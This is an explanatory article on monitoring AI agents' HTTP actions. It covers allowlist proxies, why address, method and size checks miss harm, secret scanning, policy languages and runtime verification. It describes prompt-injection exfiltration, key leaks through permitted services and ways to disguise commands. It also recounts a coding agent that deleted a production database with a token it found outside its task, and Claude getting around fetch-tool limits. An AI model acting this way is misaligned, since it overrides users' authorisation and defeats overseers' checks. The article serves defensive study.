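# Semantic inspection of AI agents' actions: why URL, method and size checks miss harm, and how well monitors catch it

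## HTTP requests, agent actions and the checks between them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, running commands and sending requests to other computers. People use agents to fix software, answer customers and query company databases. Much of this work changes something outside the conversation, such as a file, a customer record or a booking, so operators put checks between the agent and the systems it can reach. Many of these checks are syntactic, meaning that they use only the form of a request, which includes its address, type and size. Semantic inspection judges an action by what it would do, what it would affect and whether anyone authorised it. The two approaches differ in cost, speed and which harmful actions they miss.

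### From model output to a change on a server

A language model produces only text. The harness, the software around the model, turns some of that text into action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the harness as the system that processes inputs, coordinates tool calls and returns results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses the term slightly differently, for the loop that calls the model, and defines the agent as the model plus everything around it.

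A tool call is one structured request by the model to do something. For Anthropic's Claude models it contains an identifier, the name of a tool and an input object that fits a schema fixed in advance, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The model "never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*. When the tools run on the developer's side, the work goes round in a loop:

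1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of the available tools.
2. The model answers with one or more tool calls.
3. The harness runs each call, which may mean a database query, a file write or an HTTP request.
4. The harness sends the conversation back to the model with the results attached.
5. The cycle repeats from the second step until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

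When a user asks an agent to deal with duplicate support tickets, the model might call a commenting tool with a ticket number and comment text as arguments. The harness turns these into an HTTP request and sends it to the ticket service, where a program writes a row to a database. Only this last step changes the ticket data. The model never observes the database directly and receives only the server's response. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it tests agents. For a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, even if the agent says it has made the booking.

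An agent with a command line can run a script that sends requests whose details appear nowhere in the tool call. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, therefore applies its network rules to the scripts, programs and subprocesses that a command starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A check at the network boundary has the advantage of examining the request itself, whatever produced it.

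### The parts of an HTTP request

HTTP is the protocol of the web, and a large part of what agents do over a network takes the form of HTTP requests. The IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, set out the protocol's current semantics in June 2022 in a document known as RFC 9110. The request that adds the comment to the ticket might look like this:

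```
POST /v1/tickets/4812/comments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Length: 38

{"text":"Duplicate of 4790, closing."}
```

The first word is the method, which gives the general kind of operation. The path comes next and identifies a resource on the server. It may be followed by a question mark and a query, which is a string of parameters. The Host header identifies the server, and the remaining headers describe the message, here 38 bytes of JSON, a common text format for data. The body follows the blank line and contains the data for the server to process.

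RFC 9110 defines eight HTTP methods, four of which handle most requests. GET requests a current copy of a resource, PUT replaces the resource with the request body, and DELETE requests its removal. POST is less specific and requests that the resource process the body according to the resource's own rules. The IETF's examples include submitting a web form, posting a message on a bulletin board and creating a new resource. Someone who sees only the word POST therefore knows little more than that the server will process something. PUT's intent is visible to any machine along the route, but the IETF notes that its exact effect can't be determined from outside the server.

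### What "safe" means in the standard

The IETF calls a method safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", so the client neither requests nor expects any change of state on the server. Four of the eight methods are safe: GET, HEAD (a GET that returns only the headers), OPTIONS (which queries what a server supports) and TRACE (which echoes the request back). The distinction exists largely for automated programs such as search engine crawlers, which must be able to follow every link on a site without placing orders or deleting pages.

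The word "safe" sounds stronger than its definition in RFC 9110, which concerns what the client asks for and hence who answers for the result. The definition explicitly does not prevent a server from including potentially harmful behaviour in its response to a safe request. What matters to the IETF is that the client did not request that behaviour. Some of these side effects are routine. Most servers log each request, and a click on an advertisement often charges the advertiser's account.

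Other GET requests have more harmful effects. Web-based editing software commonly puts actions into the query, as in `page?do=delete`, and a crawler that sends a GET to every link on such a site would delete the pages. The IETF requires the resource owner to disable such an action when it is requested with a safe method, but the protocol cannot enforce this. Nor can web server software such as Apache or Nginx. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, assigns the responsibility to the application running behind the server. Whether a GET is actually safe therefore depends on how carefully the application's author wrote it.

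The method can also make a harmless request look risky. Many services accept searches by POST because long queries fit badly into a URL. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) note in *The HTTP QUERY Method* that it is hard to tell that such a request is a harmless read without specific knowledge of the server. They propose a new method called QUERY, which has been an internet standard since June 2026. It carries a body, as POST does, and is safe in the same sense as GET. People who write rules about methods can now treat read-only searches separately. However, a safe request may now carry a body whose contents matter, and the rules still rely on the server's author to make the method behave as labelled.

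### A proxy with an allowlist

An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, commands or tools, and a check that uses one refuses everything else. For network traffic, the check usually runs in an egress proxy, a program that forwards or refuses each outgoing request from the agent's environment. A well-documented example is OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox (a closed-off environment). NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* demonstrates it with `curl`, a command-line program for sending requests, in place of an agent.

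The sandbox starts without a network policy, so the proxy refuses every request. A GET to `api.github.com` fails with a 403 ("forbidden"), and the log records the host, port, program and reason. The operator then loads a policy that gives `curl` read-only access to that one host. The same GET now succeeds, but a POST to open an issue in a GitHub repository gets a 403, and this time the log also records the method and path.

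Behind that demonstration the proxy works through several comparisons:

1. It compares the destination and the calling program with the policy. Both must match the same entry, as NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* specifies, so permission for one program to reach a host does not extend to the others. OpenShell also takes a fingerprint of the program file at first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes.
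2. It looks up the numerical address behind the host name and rejects internal addresses that the policy has not declared. Otherwise a permitted name could lead to a private database.
3. It decrypts the traffic. A proxy that carries encrypted web traffic ordinarily opens a tunnel to a host and port and forwards the bytes blindly, which would leave it nothing else to check. OpenShell's proxy ends the encrypted connection itself, with a certificate that the sandbox's programs trust, and can then read the request inside.
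4. It compares the method and path with the rules for that host. The "read-only" setting in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* permits GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, and "read-write" adds POST, PUT and PATCH (a partial update) but leaves out DELETE. An operator can also write narrower rules, for instance one method on paths of a certain pattern with certain query parameters.
5. It forwards the request, or refuses it with a 403 and logs the refusal.

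How much the proxy blocks depends on its configuration. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the proxy by default only logs rule violations at the fourth step and forwards the request anyway, until the operator switches the setting from "audit" to "enforce". If the operator does not declare a protocol for a host, no request rules apply there, and requests with any method and path pass. Routing an agent's traffic through a proxy may therefore provide little protection.

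Many proxies also cap the size of a request, though NVIDIA's schema lists no field for this. HTTP sets few limits on length because, as the IETF explains, suitable lengths vary widely with the deployment, so the operator chooses the cap. A declared length, like the 38 in the example above, lets a proxy refuse a large upload before the body arrives. The cap offers some protection against bulk copying, since a customer database of several gigabytes will not fit into one request of a hundred kilobytes.

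OpenAI's controls for Codex in the cloud are simpler. The agent has no internet access by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, an operator who turns access on can restrict it to a list of permitted domains and can also limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. A preset list for software development covers about seventy domains, including github.com, google.com and npmjs.org, the registry for JavaScript packages.

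### What such checks do well

These rules mostly compare strings. The comparison adds almost no delay, takes almost no compute, and always gives the same result for the same request. An engineer can read the policy to work out in advance what it will permit, and can find the reason for a refusal in the log. Because HTTP is stateless, each request can be understood on its own, so the proxy can apply its rules without remembering earlier requests.

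Domain allowlists are most useful for stopping traffic to unknown destinations. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue whose text contains a command that sends the latest commit, the most recent saved change to the code, to an outside server at httpbin.org. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content the agent reads and meant to redirect it. If the agent runs the command, the data leaks unless the allowlist excludes httpbin.org. The block works however convincing the issue's text is because it does not depend on the model's judgment, which is probably the best argument for having an allowlist. The security firm PromptArmor argues similarly in *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) that data theft will likely fail if a successful injection cannot route traffic to a domain the attacker controls.

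The argument applies only to destinations that are not on the allowlist. A request to an allowed destination can satisfy every rule of this kind and still do harm. NVIDIA warns that data could leave through any permitted endpoint, and PromptArmor points out that anyone can publish on npm or GitHub.

### Semantic inspection and its two kinds of error

The ticket comment shows that a semantic inspector needs information a proxy of this kind lacks. If the agent put a customer's password in the comment, the host, path and method would stay the same and the size would hardly change, so the inspector would have to read the body. If the agent sent the original comment but the user had asked only for a list of the duplicates, the request would be identical but unauthorised, and the evidence would be in the conversation. To catch both cases, an inspector needs the body, the user's instructions, and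 some idea of what the server does with what it receives.

Fixed rules that search the body for certain patterns can do part of this. An action monitor, a separate model or program that approves, blocks or flags an agent's actions, can attempt more of it, and today that monitor is often itself a language model. Reviewers can also read the transcript, the full record of what the agent did, once the work is over. All of these make mistakes, as do allowlists, and the mistakes fall into two classes:

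| | Check blocks or flags the action | Check lets the action through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | True positive | False negative |
| **Harmless action** | False positive | True negative |

A rule that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS can produce both false negatives and false positives. It allows a GET to `page?do=delete`, even if the site's owner has carelessly let that request delete data, and it blocks a POST that only runs a search.

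The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful actions that a check lets through. Recall is the share of harmful actions that it catches, or one minus the FNR. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks or flags.

In a hypothetical example, an agent performs 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and a monitor blocks 15 of the harmful actions and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its FNR is 5/20, or 25%, its recall is 75%, and its FPR is 49/980, or 5%. Each rate means little without the other, because a monitor can reach an FNR of zero by blocking everything or an FPR of zero by blocking nothing. Neither rate is the share of blocked actions that were harmful. In this example, 49 of the 64 blocked actions, about three in four, were harmless despite the 5% FPR, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1.

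## Why URL, method and size do not reveal harm

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove the test contacts from a company's customer database. Test contacts are made-up records that staff created to try out the software. The database accepts every request at a single address. The agent has a token, a string of characters that identifies an account to the server and gives the sender that account's permissions. The agent's request might begin like this:

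```
POST /graphql HTTP/1.1
Host: crm.example.com
Authorization: Bearer [token]
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Length: 101
```

Any of these three bodies could follow (the letters are labels and not part of the request):

```
A  {"query":"mutation { deleteContacts(ids: [9001, 9002, 9003]) { id name email phone company city } }"}

B  {"query":"mutation { deleteContacts(ids: [1041, 1042, 1043]) { id name email phone company city } }"}

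C  {"query":"mutation { addNote(board: 7, text: \"EXAMPLEKEYEXAMPLEKEYEXAMPLEKEYEXAMPLEKEY\") { id } }"}
```

The bodies are in GraphQL, a language for reading and changing data on a server. A "mutation" is an operation that changes data, and the inner braces list the fields that the server should return. Request A deletes three test contacts, as the user asked. Request B deletes three real customers. Request C saves a 40-character access key as a note on notice board 7, which outsiders can read without logging in. All three requests have the same host, path and method, and each body is 101 bytes long.

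An agent could send B or C without ill intent. It might misread a list of contact numbers, copy a key into a note along with the error message that contained it, or follow a prompt injection. The four fields would be the same in every case.

### Why the two error rates sum to 1

A check that uses only the host, path, method and size makes its decision from those four values, perhaps with an element of chance. Since A and B have the same four values, the check must block both with the same probability, p. Request A is harmless, so the FPR on this pair is p. Request B is harmful and gets through with probability 1 − p, which is the FNR. Therefore:

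FPR + FNR = p + (1 − p) = 1

An operator can choose p but cannot change the sum. A rule that refuses every POST to this host has p = 1, so it always stops both B and the work the user asked for. A rule that permits POST has p = 0, so it lets both through. A size cap of 100 bytes blocks both requests, and a cap of 101 bytes passes both. The same is true if C replaces B.

A check that ignores the request and blocks 30% of traffic at random also has error rates that sum to 1, so on this pair no rule about form does better than random blocking. A language model or an experienced engineer who saw only these four fields would do no better.

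Not all real traffic consists of such pairs, but a standard result in statistics covers the general case. Let D be the total variation distance between the forms of harmful and harmless requests. D is half the sum, over all possible forms, of the absolute difference between a form's share of the harmful requests and its share of the harmless ones. It is 0 if the two groups have the same mix of forms and 1 if they have no form in common. The lowest sum of FPR and FNR that any check on form can reach is 1 − D.

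In a hypothetical company, 70% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones go to hosts that are not on the allowlist, and the other requests look alike. D is then 0.69, so the sum of FNR and FPR cannot fall below 0.31. The allowlist reaches this minimum, with an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 1%. It is a useful check, but every harmful request it misses goes to a permitted host, and no further rule about form can catch a share of those without blocking the same share of harmless requests to permitted hosts.

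D can also shrink once the check is in place. An attacker who knows the allowlist will aim for a permitted host, and an agent whose request is blocked may look for another route to the same goal. An FNR measured on traffic from before the check may therefore be too low.

A check that remembers earlier requests could, for instance, stop an agent after fifty POSTs in a minute. This helps against harm that takes many requests, but B and C each take only one.

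### One method for many operations

The method in the example reveals little because the meaning of a POST in HTTP depends on the resource that receives it. GraphQL's *Serving over HTTP* requires servers to accept POST for both queries, which read data, and mutations, which change it. The JSON field that holds the operation is named "query" in either case. A harmless search of the customer database could begin with the same five lines as request B.

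A single request body can also hold several operations, and a separate field selects which one runs. The server should return a 2xx status code, HTTP's signal for success, whenever the response contains some data, even if it also lists errors. An operator who logs only addresses, methods and status codes would therefore have trouble working out which operations ran and which partly failed.

The recommended design for GraphQL reflects this. The server identifies the sender before it runs the operation, but it should wait until execution to decide, in the application's own code, what the sender may do. By then the server has parsed the body and can look up the records it refers to. A proxy that reads only the method and path decides much earlier and with much less information.

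Other interfaces also specify the action in the request body. In JSON-RPC, a common convention for calling functions on another computer, the body names the function and supplies its arguments. The request is usually a POST whether the function looks up an account balance or closes the account. Some services also have batch endpoints, which accept a list of operations in one body. A POST containing twenty reads and a deletion would have the same method and path as one containing twenty-one reads.

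Some services do put the operation where a syntactic check can use it. In InfluxDB, a database for time-stamped measurements, a client deletes a database over HTTP by sending a DELETE request with the database's name in the query string, according to InfluxData's *Delete a database*. OpenShell's "read-write" setting does not allow DELETE, so a proxy that enforces it would stop this request but pass A, B and C. How much protection the rule gives therefore depends on how the database's developers designed its API.

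The QUERY method will not help much with this example, because A, B and C all change data and would remain POST requests. It may also take time to be adopted. QUERY is the first new standard method since PATCH in 2010 (InfoQ, *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests*, 2026), and GraphQL's guide covers only POST and GET.

Permitting only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS would not solve the problem. For the customer database, this is the case p = 1, where the agent cannot delete the test contacts at all. The rule also does not prevent every change of state. The GraphQL guide restricts GET to queries, but a server that does not enforce this will run a mutation from an ordinary link, the same problem as with `page?do=delete`.

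Tool labels raise a similar problem before any HTTP request exists. OpenAI's Codex asks for approval whenever an app's tool is labeled destructive. This works well if the app has one tool for deleting contacts and another for searching them. But if a single tool can send any GraphQL document, its author must choose one label for everything it does. Leaving off the destructive label lets B pass this check, while adding it makes Codex ask for approval of every search, and users may soon approve requests without reading them.

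Submitting an approved form can also cause harm. Web forms commonly use POST, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

### Addresses that many people share

Request B goes to the company's own database, which the agent needs to do its job, so an allowlist cannot exclude that host. The path does not reveal the harm either. Many web interfaces give each record its own path, but GraphQL requests all go to one address, usually `/graphql`, whichever record they concern.

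The company could instead buy a database that gives each contact its own path. Request A would then become three requests, the first being `DELETE /contacts/9001`. A and B would differ in form, so the error rates would no longer have to sum to 1. But the operator would still need a rule that permits deleting only contacts 9001 to 9003, and could write it only by knowing in advance which contacts were tests. For a one-off task, listing the permitted paths may take longer than deleting the contacts by hand.

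Request C would gain less. Its path might become `/boards/7/notes`, the same path as every harmless note on that board. The operator can block the path if agents have no reason to write on a public board. Otherwise, the harm is entirely in the note's text.

Request C is an in-band leak, meaning that secret data leaves inside an otherwise ordinary request to a permitted service. It happens in stages:

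1. The agent comes across the key, for example in a configuration file or in the output of a command.
2. It puts the key in a text field of a request to a permitted host.
3. The proxy finds that the host, path, method and size all satisfy its rules, and forwards the request.
4. The server saves the note.
5. An outsider opens the notice board and reads the key.

The last stage takes place between the outsider's computer and the server, so the company's proxy never handles that traffic. The proxy could have stopped only the request that looked ordinary.

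Such leaks can happen in more ways through services with many customers than through a company's own database. PromptArmor describes several ways data can reach an outsider through a reputable domain. The agent may write to a place anyone can read, such as a public code repository, or to one an outsider controls, such as an online form whose answers go to its creator. Or a prompt injection may supply the outsider's own credential, so that the data goes to the outsider's account. The host and path can then be the same as in the company's legitimate requests, with only a header differing.

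Wildcards in an allowlist make this worse. An operator who wants an agent to reach one storage area on Amazon's cloud might permit every address ending in `amazonaws.com`. Any other Amazon customer, including an attacker, can register a matching address. PromptArmor recommends listing the exact address instead. This works where the service gives each customer a separate address, but not for Google's online forms, which share the address `docs.google.com` with documents that a company may need its agent to read.

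These risks affect OpenAI's preset allowlist for software development. PromptArmor warns that the list leaves several ways for data to get out, and security researchers have demonstrated attacks on it that still worked when PromptArmor published its guidance.

A GET request can also carry data out, because the address itself can contain text. In a common attack, a hidden instruction tells the agent to add private data to the end of a web address and then open it. The site's owner can then read the data in the server's log. Anthropic's web-fetching tool cannot open arbitrary addresses that Claude makes up, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, considers this the tool's most protective restriction against such attacks. Enforcing it already goes beyond checking the request's form, because it requires the conversation to see where an address came from. In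 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had got around limits in its fetch tool during evaluations or internal use, with minimal effect on the outside world.

### What a size limit leaves out

A 40-character key takes up 40 bytes in the usual encoding, so 1,024 bytes can hold 25 copies of it. A size cap low enough to block a key would also block most useful requests. Request A, which deletes three contacts and contains no secret, is two and a half times as long as the key.

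Size caps are useful when harm grows with the amount of data, as it roughly does in bulk copying. Under a cap of 100 kilobytes, copying a five-gigabyte database would take about 50,000 requests, and a check that counts requests could notice them. But a key is short, and its value depends on what it opens. An outsider who reads the key in request C's note may be able to copy the whole database from another computer, in traffic that the company's proxy does not handle.

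With deletions, size and harm can even run in opposite directions. Request A lists its three contacts one by one, and a request to delete thirty would be longer. If the database had an operation for deleting every contact, the whole body could be this:

```
{"query":"mutation { deleteAllContacts }"}
```

It is 42 bytes long, less than half the length of request A.

The sender also has considerable control over size. JSON permits extra spaces between its elements, so an attacker could usually pad a short harmful request to match the size of a harmless one, though the example above needed no padding. Senders can also make requests shorter. GraphQL servers can store long operations in advance and let the client send a short identifier instead of the full text, so a few dozen bytes may start an operation whose definition runs to pages. Someone reading the body then learns less about the operation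 unless they also have the server's list of stored operations.

Recognising the key in request C requires reading the note's text. Secret scanners do this by searching for the patterns of known keys.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent sent a real request much like B. PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records, kept its production database, the live one its customers depended on, with the cloud host Railway. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, dates the deletion to 24 April.

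PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident about 30 hours after it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. These first-hand accounts are more useful here than the press coverage, some of which is careless. For example, Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, the coding tool in which the agent ran, and does not mention the request or the token.

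According to Crane, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set about fixing the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of disk storage. To do this, it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

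Crane and Abdelwahab print the same command. It sent a POST to the path `/graphql/v2` on the host `backboard.railway.app`, with the token in the Authorization header and this operation in the body:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Railway's server immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds. The volume's backups were no longer visible either, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On the Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings.

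Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway tokens can be restricted. Crane created the token to add and remove custom domain names, and writes that every Railway token has full powers over the account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace or project, and that this one had account-wide access, the broadest kind. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. By his own description, the narrower tokens are limited in where they work but not in which operations they can perform, which supports Crane's objection that a token created for domain names could delete data. Still, a token restricted to the staging environment might well have prevented the loss. Neither disputes that the agent had a valid token that permitted the deletion.

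Rules about URL, method and size would have had little basis for singling out the request. PocketOS ran its systems on Railway, so an operator could easily have put Railway's host on the allowlist. Leaving it off would have stopped the request, and would have been right if the task did not need Railway. A ban on POST would also have stopped it, along with every other change through that interface. The body was about 89 bytes, assuming the volume's identifier had the usual 36 characters, so any practical size cap would have let it through.

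Railway's own server had the whole request, but Abdelwahab explains that it handled the request like one from a deployment script, because the contract had always been that an operation would run when a client with a valid token called it. Deleting an unwanted staging volume would have taken the same request with a different identifier. The name `volumeDelete` shows that the request is destructive, but someone would have to look up the identifier to learn that the volume held live customer data.

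The agent may not have known either. When Crane asked it to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, since it may be a plausible story that fits the outcome, but this one is consistent with the rest of Crane's account. The agent also acknowledged that nobody had asked it to delete anything, so even deleting a staging volume would have gone beyond its task.

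Railway recovered PocketOS's data, according to a 27 April update from Crane quoted by Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the interface the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay there. Such a delay works without anyone judging the request, and it would give the company in the example two days to notice request B. It would not help with request C, because once an outsider has read the key, the company can only cancel the key and find out what the outsider did in the meantime.

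## Reading the payload with fixed rules

The body of the PocketOS request contained the word `volumeDelete`, so a rule that searched bodies for that word could have stopped it. Such a rule is as mechanical as one about hosts or methods, but it uses the request's content. The three requests to the customer database show how much such rules can catch. Request A deletes test contacts as the user asked, B deletes real customers, and C puts an access key on a public notice board.

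### From the body to an operation and its arguments

A plain search for the word "delete" flags A and B. It also flags a harmless note that reads "Please delete the old price list", and it misses an operation named `purgeContacts`. A more reliable check parses the body first, which means working out its structure from the grammar of the language. For a GraphQL request this takes four steps:

1. The checker decodes the JSON and takes out the text of the "query" field, along with the "variables" field, where clients often put the arguments.
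2. It turns the text into a tree that keeps operation names, arguments and quoted text apart.
3. If the text holds several operations, it finds the one that will run and fills in the variables.
4. It lists each function that the operation calls, with its arguments.

The parser now treats the word "delete" inside a note as quoted text, so the word no longer triggers the rule. GraphQL lets a client give a result any label, so an attacker could try to disguise a deletion by writing `getContacts: deleteContacts(ids: [1041])`, but the parser still reports a call to `deleteContacts`.

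The checker must read the body exactly as the server does. If a JSON body contains two "query" fields, some programs use the first and others the last, so an attacker could get the checker to approve one operation while the server runs the other.

Parsing separates request C from the other two because C calls `addNote`. A and B both call `deleteContacts`, and the numbers 9001 and 1041 don't show which contact is a customer.

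Shell commands are harder to parse because the same command can take many forms. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which deletes everything on the disk but never puts the delete command `rm` next to its arguments. Yang's software rewrites each command in several ways to undo such tricks, then applies its rules to every version. It gave the right verdict on 96.7% of 630 test scenarios, and on about 93% of the disguised commands. However, Yang ran this test after patching the rules and does not present it as a test on unseen cases.

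### Searching for secrets

A secret scanner's most dependable method is to match known formats. Many GitHub tokens, for example, start with `ghp_`, and one common kind of Amazon key identifier starts with `AKIA`. Ordinary text rarely contains these strings by chance, so a payload that contains one is usually worth blocking. But the secret half of an Amazon key pair is 40 random-looking characters with no prefix to match.

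For such keys, scanners measure how random a string looks, using its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are the i-th distinct character. The entropy of a 40-character string ranges from 0 bits per character, when one character is repeated throughout, to about 5.3, when all 40 are different. A random 40-character key drawn from 64 symbols usually has about 4.8, so a threshold of 4.5 would catch most of them. The stand-in key in request C has only 2.8 because it repeats the same ten letters, but a real key in its place would probably exceed the threshold.

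The choice of threshold is a compromise between missed keys and false alarms. A key written in hexadecimal, which has only 16 symbols, cannot exceed 4 bits of entropy per character. A lower threshold would catch it, but would also flag the identifiers that the version-control system Git gives to saved changes, which are often 40 hexadecimal characters long and are common in programmers' notes. A memorable password such as `autumn-rain` has no fixed format and too little entropy to stand out. An operator with a list of the company's secrets can search for exact copies, but this misses a key that the sender has reversed or split between two notes.

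The operator also has to specify where each secret may go. All three requests carry a valid token in the Authorization header, so a scanner that flagged tokens there would block all of them. A scanner that checks only the bodies can separate C from A and B, but not A from B.

### Policy languages over tool calls

A policy language lets an operator write rules about an agent's actions without changing the agent. The rules usually apply to the tool call, before the harness turns it into a request. In the language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) present in *AgentSpec*, a rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. A rule for the customer database might look like this:

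```
rule @protect_customers
trigger delete_contacts
check !all_test_contacts
enforce stop
end
```

This rule stops B and allows A, provided that someone can write `all_test_contacts`, a small program that returns true or false. That is easy if the database marks its test contacts. Otherwise, the program needs a list of them or has to rely on names such as "Test User", which is less reliable. The language makes the rule easy to read, but writing the condition can still be hard, as it is for `contains_sensitive_info`, one of AgentSpec's own examples.

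Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a benchmark of risky programming instructions in 25 categories. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run (79%). Most of the misses came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw, and without those categories the rules flagged 91%. About one in six of the flagged programs proved harmless on inspection. The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of each risk, so the rules would probably do worse on risks nobody had described in advance.

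Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, address the problem that different tasks need different rules. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model writes a policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has read any outside content.
2. Progent compares each tool call with the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. When a tool returns new information, the language model may propose a new policy.
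4. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked.
5. If it would not, the new policy takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval.

A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows. The agent's permissions can therefore be narrowed automatically, but expanding them requires approval.

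For the contact task, the first policy might allow a search and any deletion of contacts. Once the search returned contacts 9001 to 9003, the model could narrow the deletion rule to those three numbers. Progent would then pass A and block B. It would also block C, because no rule covers notes. This is the best result so far, but it depends on the model reading the search results correctly. If the model put customer 1041 in the rule by mistake, Progent would let the agent delete that customer every time. The rule would also be simpler if deletion had its own tool that takes a list of numbers. With a single tool that sends any GraphQL text, the rule would have to match patterns in one long string.

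On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that handle banking, travel, email and Slack messages, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy alone reduced it to 2.5%. In these tests the researchers approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore did not contribute to the low attack rate, which mainly shows that the model (GPT-4o) wrote sensible policies.

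Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. If the user had asked for a note on board 7, the policy would probably allow any text there, including the key. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people who write such policies by hand easily make mistakes, even with Progent's checking tools.

### Rules over sequences of calls

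Some harm is visible only across several calls. Yang includes a rule for an agent that reads a file of keys, encodes the contents and then sends a POST. A similar rule could catch request C if the agent had read the key from a configuration file earlier in the session. But coding agents routinely read configuration files and send POSTs, so a rule without the encoding step would raise many false alarms.

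Runtime verification is the field that checks a system's record of events against formal rules. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied it to agents. One of their rules is:

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

Under this rule, every destructive action in the record must come after an approval for that action. Four similar rules cover payments, sending data out, switching off protections, and changing settings or operating devices.

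The researchers used recorded runs from existing benchmarks instead of running agents themselves. They sorted the tool calls into types by keywords in the tools' names, then passed the resulting events through a monitor. The benchmarks included AgentDojo, STAC (483 attacks built from calls that mostly look harmless on their own) and R-Judge (a labelled set of safe and unsafe agent records).

| Recorded runs | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
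|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all settings | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) | 29.3% (36 of 123) |
| AgentDojo, banking only | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, travel only | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| STAC | 71.8% (347 of 483) | no harmless runs in the set |
| R-Judge | 23.6% (71 of 301) | 16.3% (44 of 270) |

The AgentDojo rows are for runs with GPT-4o, and all the rates are per run, not per action. FNR and FPR sum to 0.59 for AgentDojo as a whole, where random blocking would give 1. They sum to 0.93 for R-Judge, so the rules do little better than chance on it. Kekatos and colleagues explain that most of the unsafe R-Judge records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy, which can't be detected from the order of the calls. They consider the AgentDojo false-alarm rate too high for blocking actions but acceptable for choosing which runs a person should review.

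The flags also often came late. In AgentDojo, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks and only at that call in another 17.7%. In STAC, a rule fired before the last step in 11.8% of the attacks.

Much of the imprecision comes from the recordings. An AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so nobody approves a proposed action and the "approved" part of the rule never applies. This reduces the rule to a list of risky action types, and a simple keyword filter would give the same verdicts. Keywords also caused errors, because the researchers at first counted "ack" as a sign of approval and it matched the names of unrelated Slack tools.

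The deletion rule would treat A and B alike, since both delete contacts and neither has a separate approval on record. Request C would probably pass, because the five rules do not cover adding text to an existing document.

### Tracking where data came from

In AgentDojo's banking runs, an honest payment and a theft can consist of the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. They differ in the account number, which appears among the past transactions in the honest run but only in the text of an email in the theft.

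Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that flags a payment only if the payee is missing from earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment, this reduced false alarms in the banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email recipients reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. Only 25 of the banking runs were harmless, but the payment rule also reduced false alarms across 700 harmless banking runs with many models.

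The researchers then attacked their own rule. They planted one line in the agent's reading material that listed the attacker's account in the format of a directory entry. With that line in place, the rule passed 94% of the payments and 99% of the emails it had previously flagged. They repaired the rule by trusting an account number only if it came from a lookup the agent itself had made. None of the planted lines worked against the repaired rule, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat it.

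The CaMeL design (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds this kind of tracking into the agent. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model processes untrusted content and can fill in values, but cannot call tools. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels before each call.

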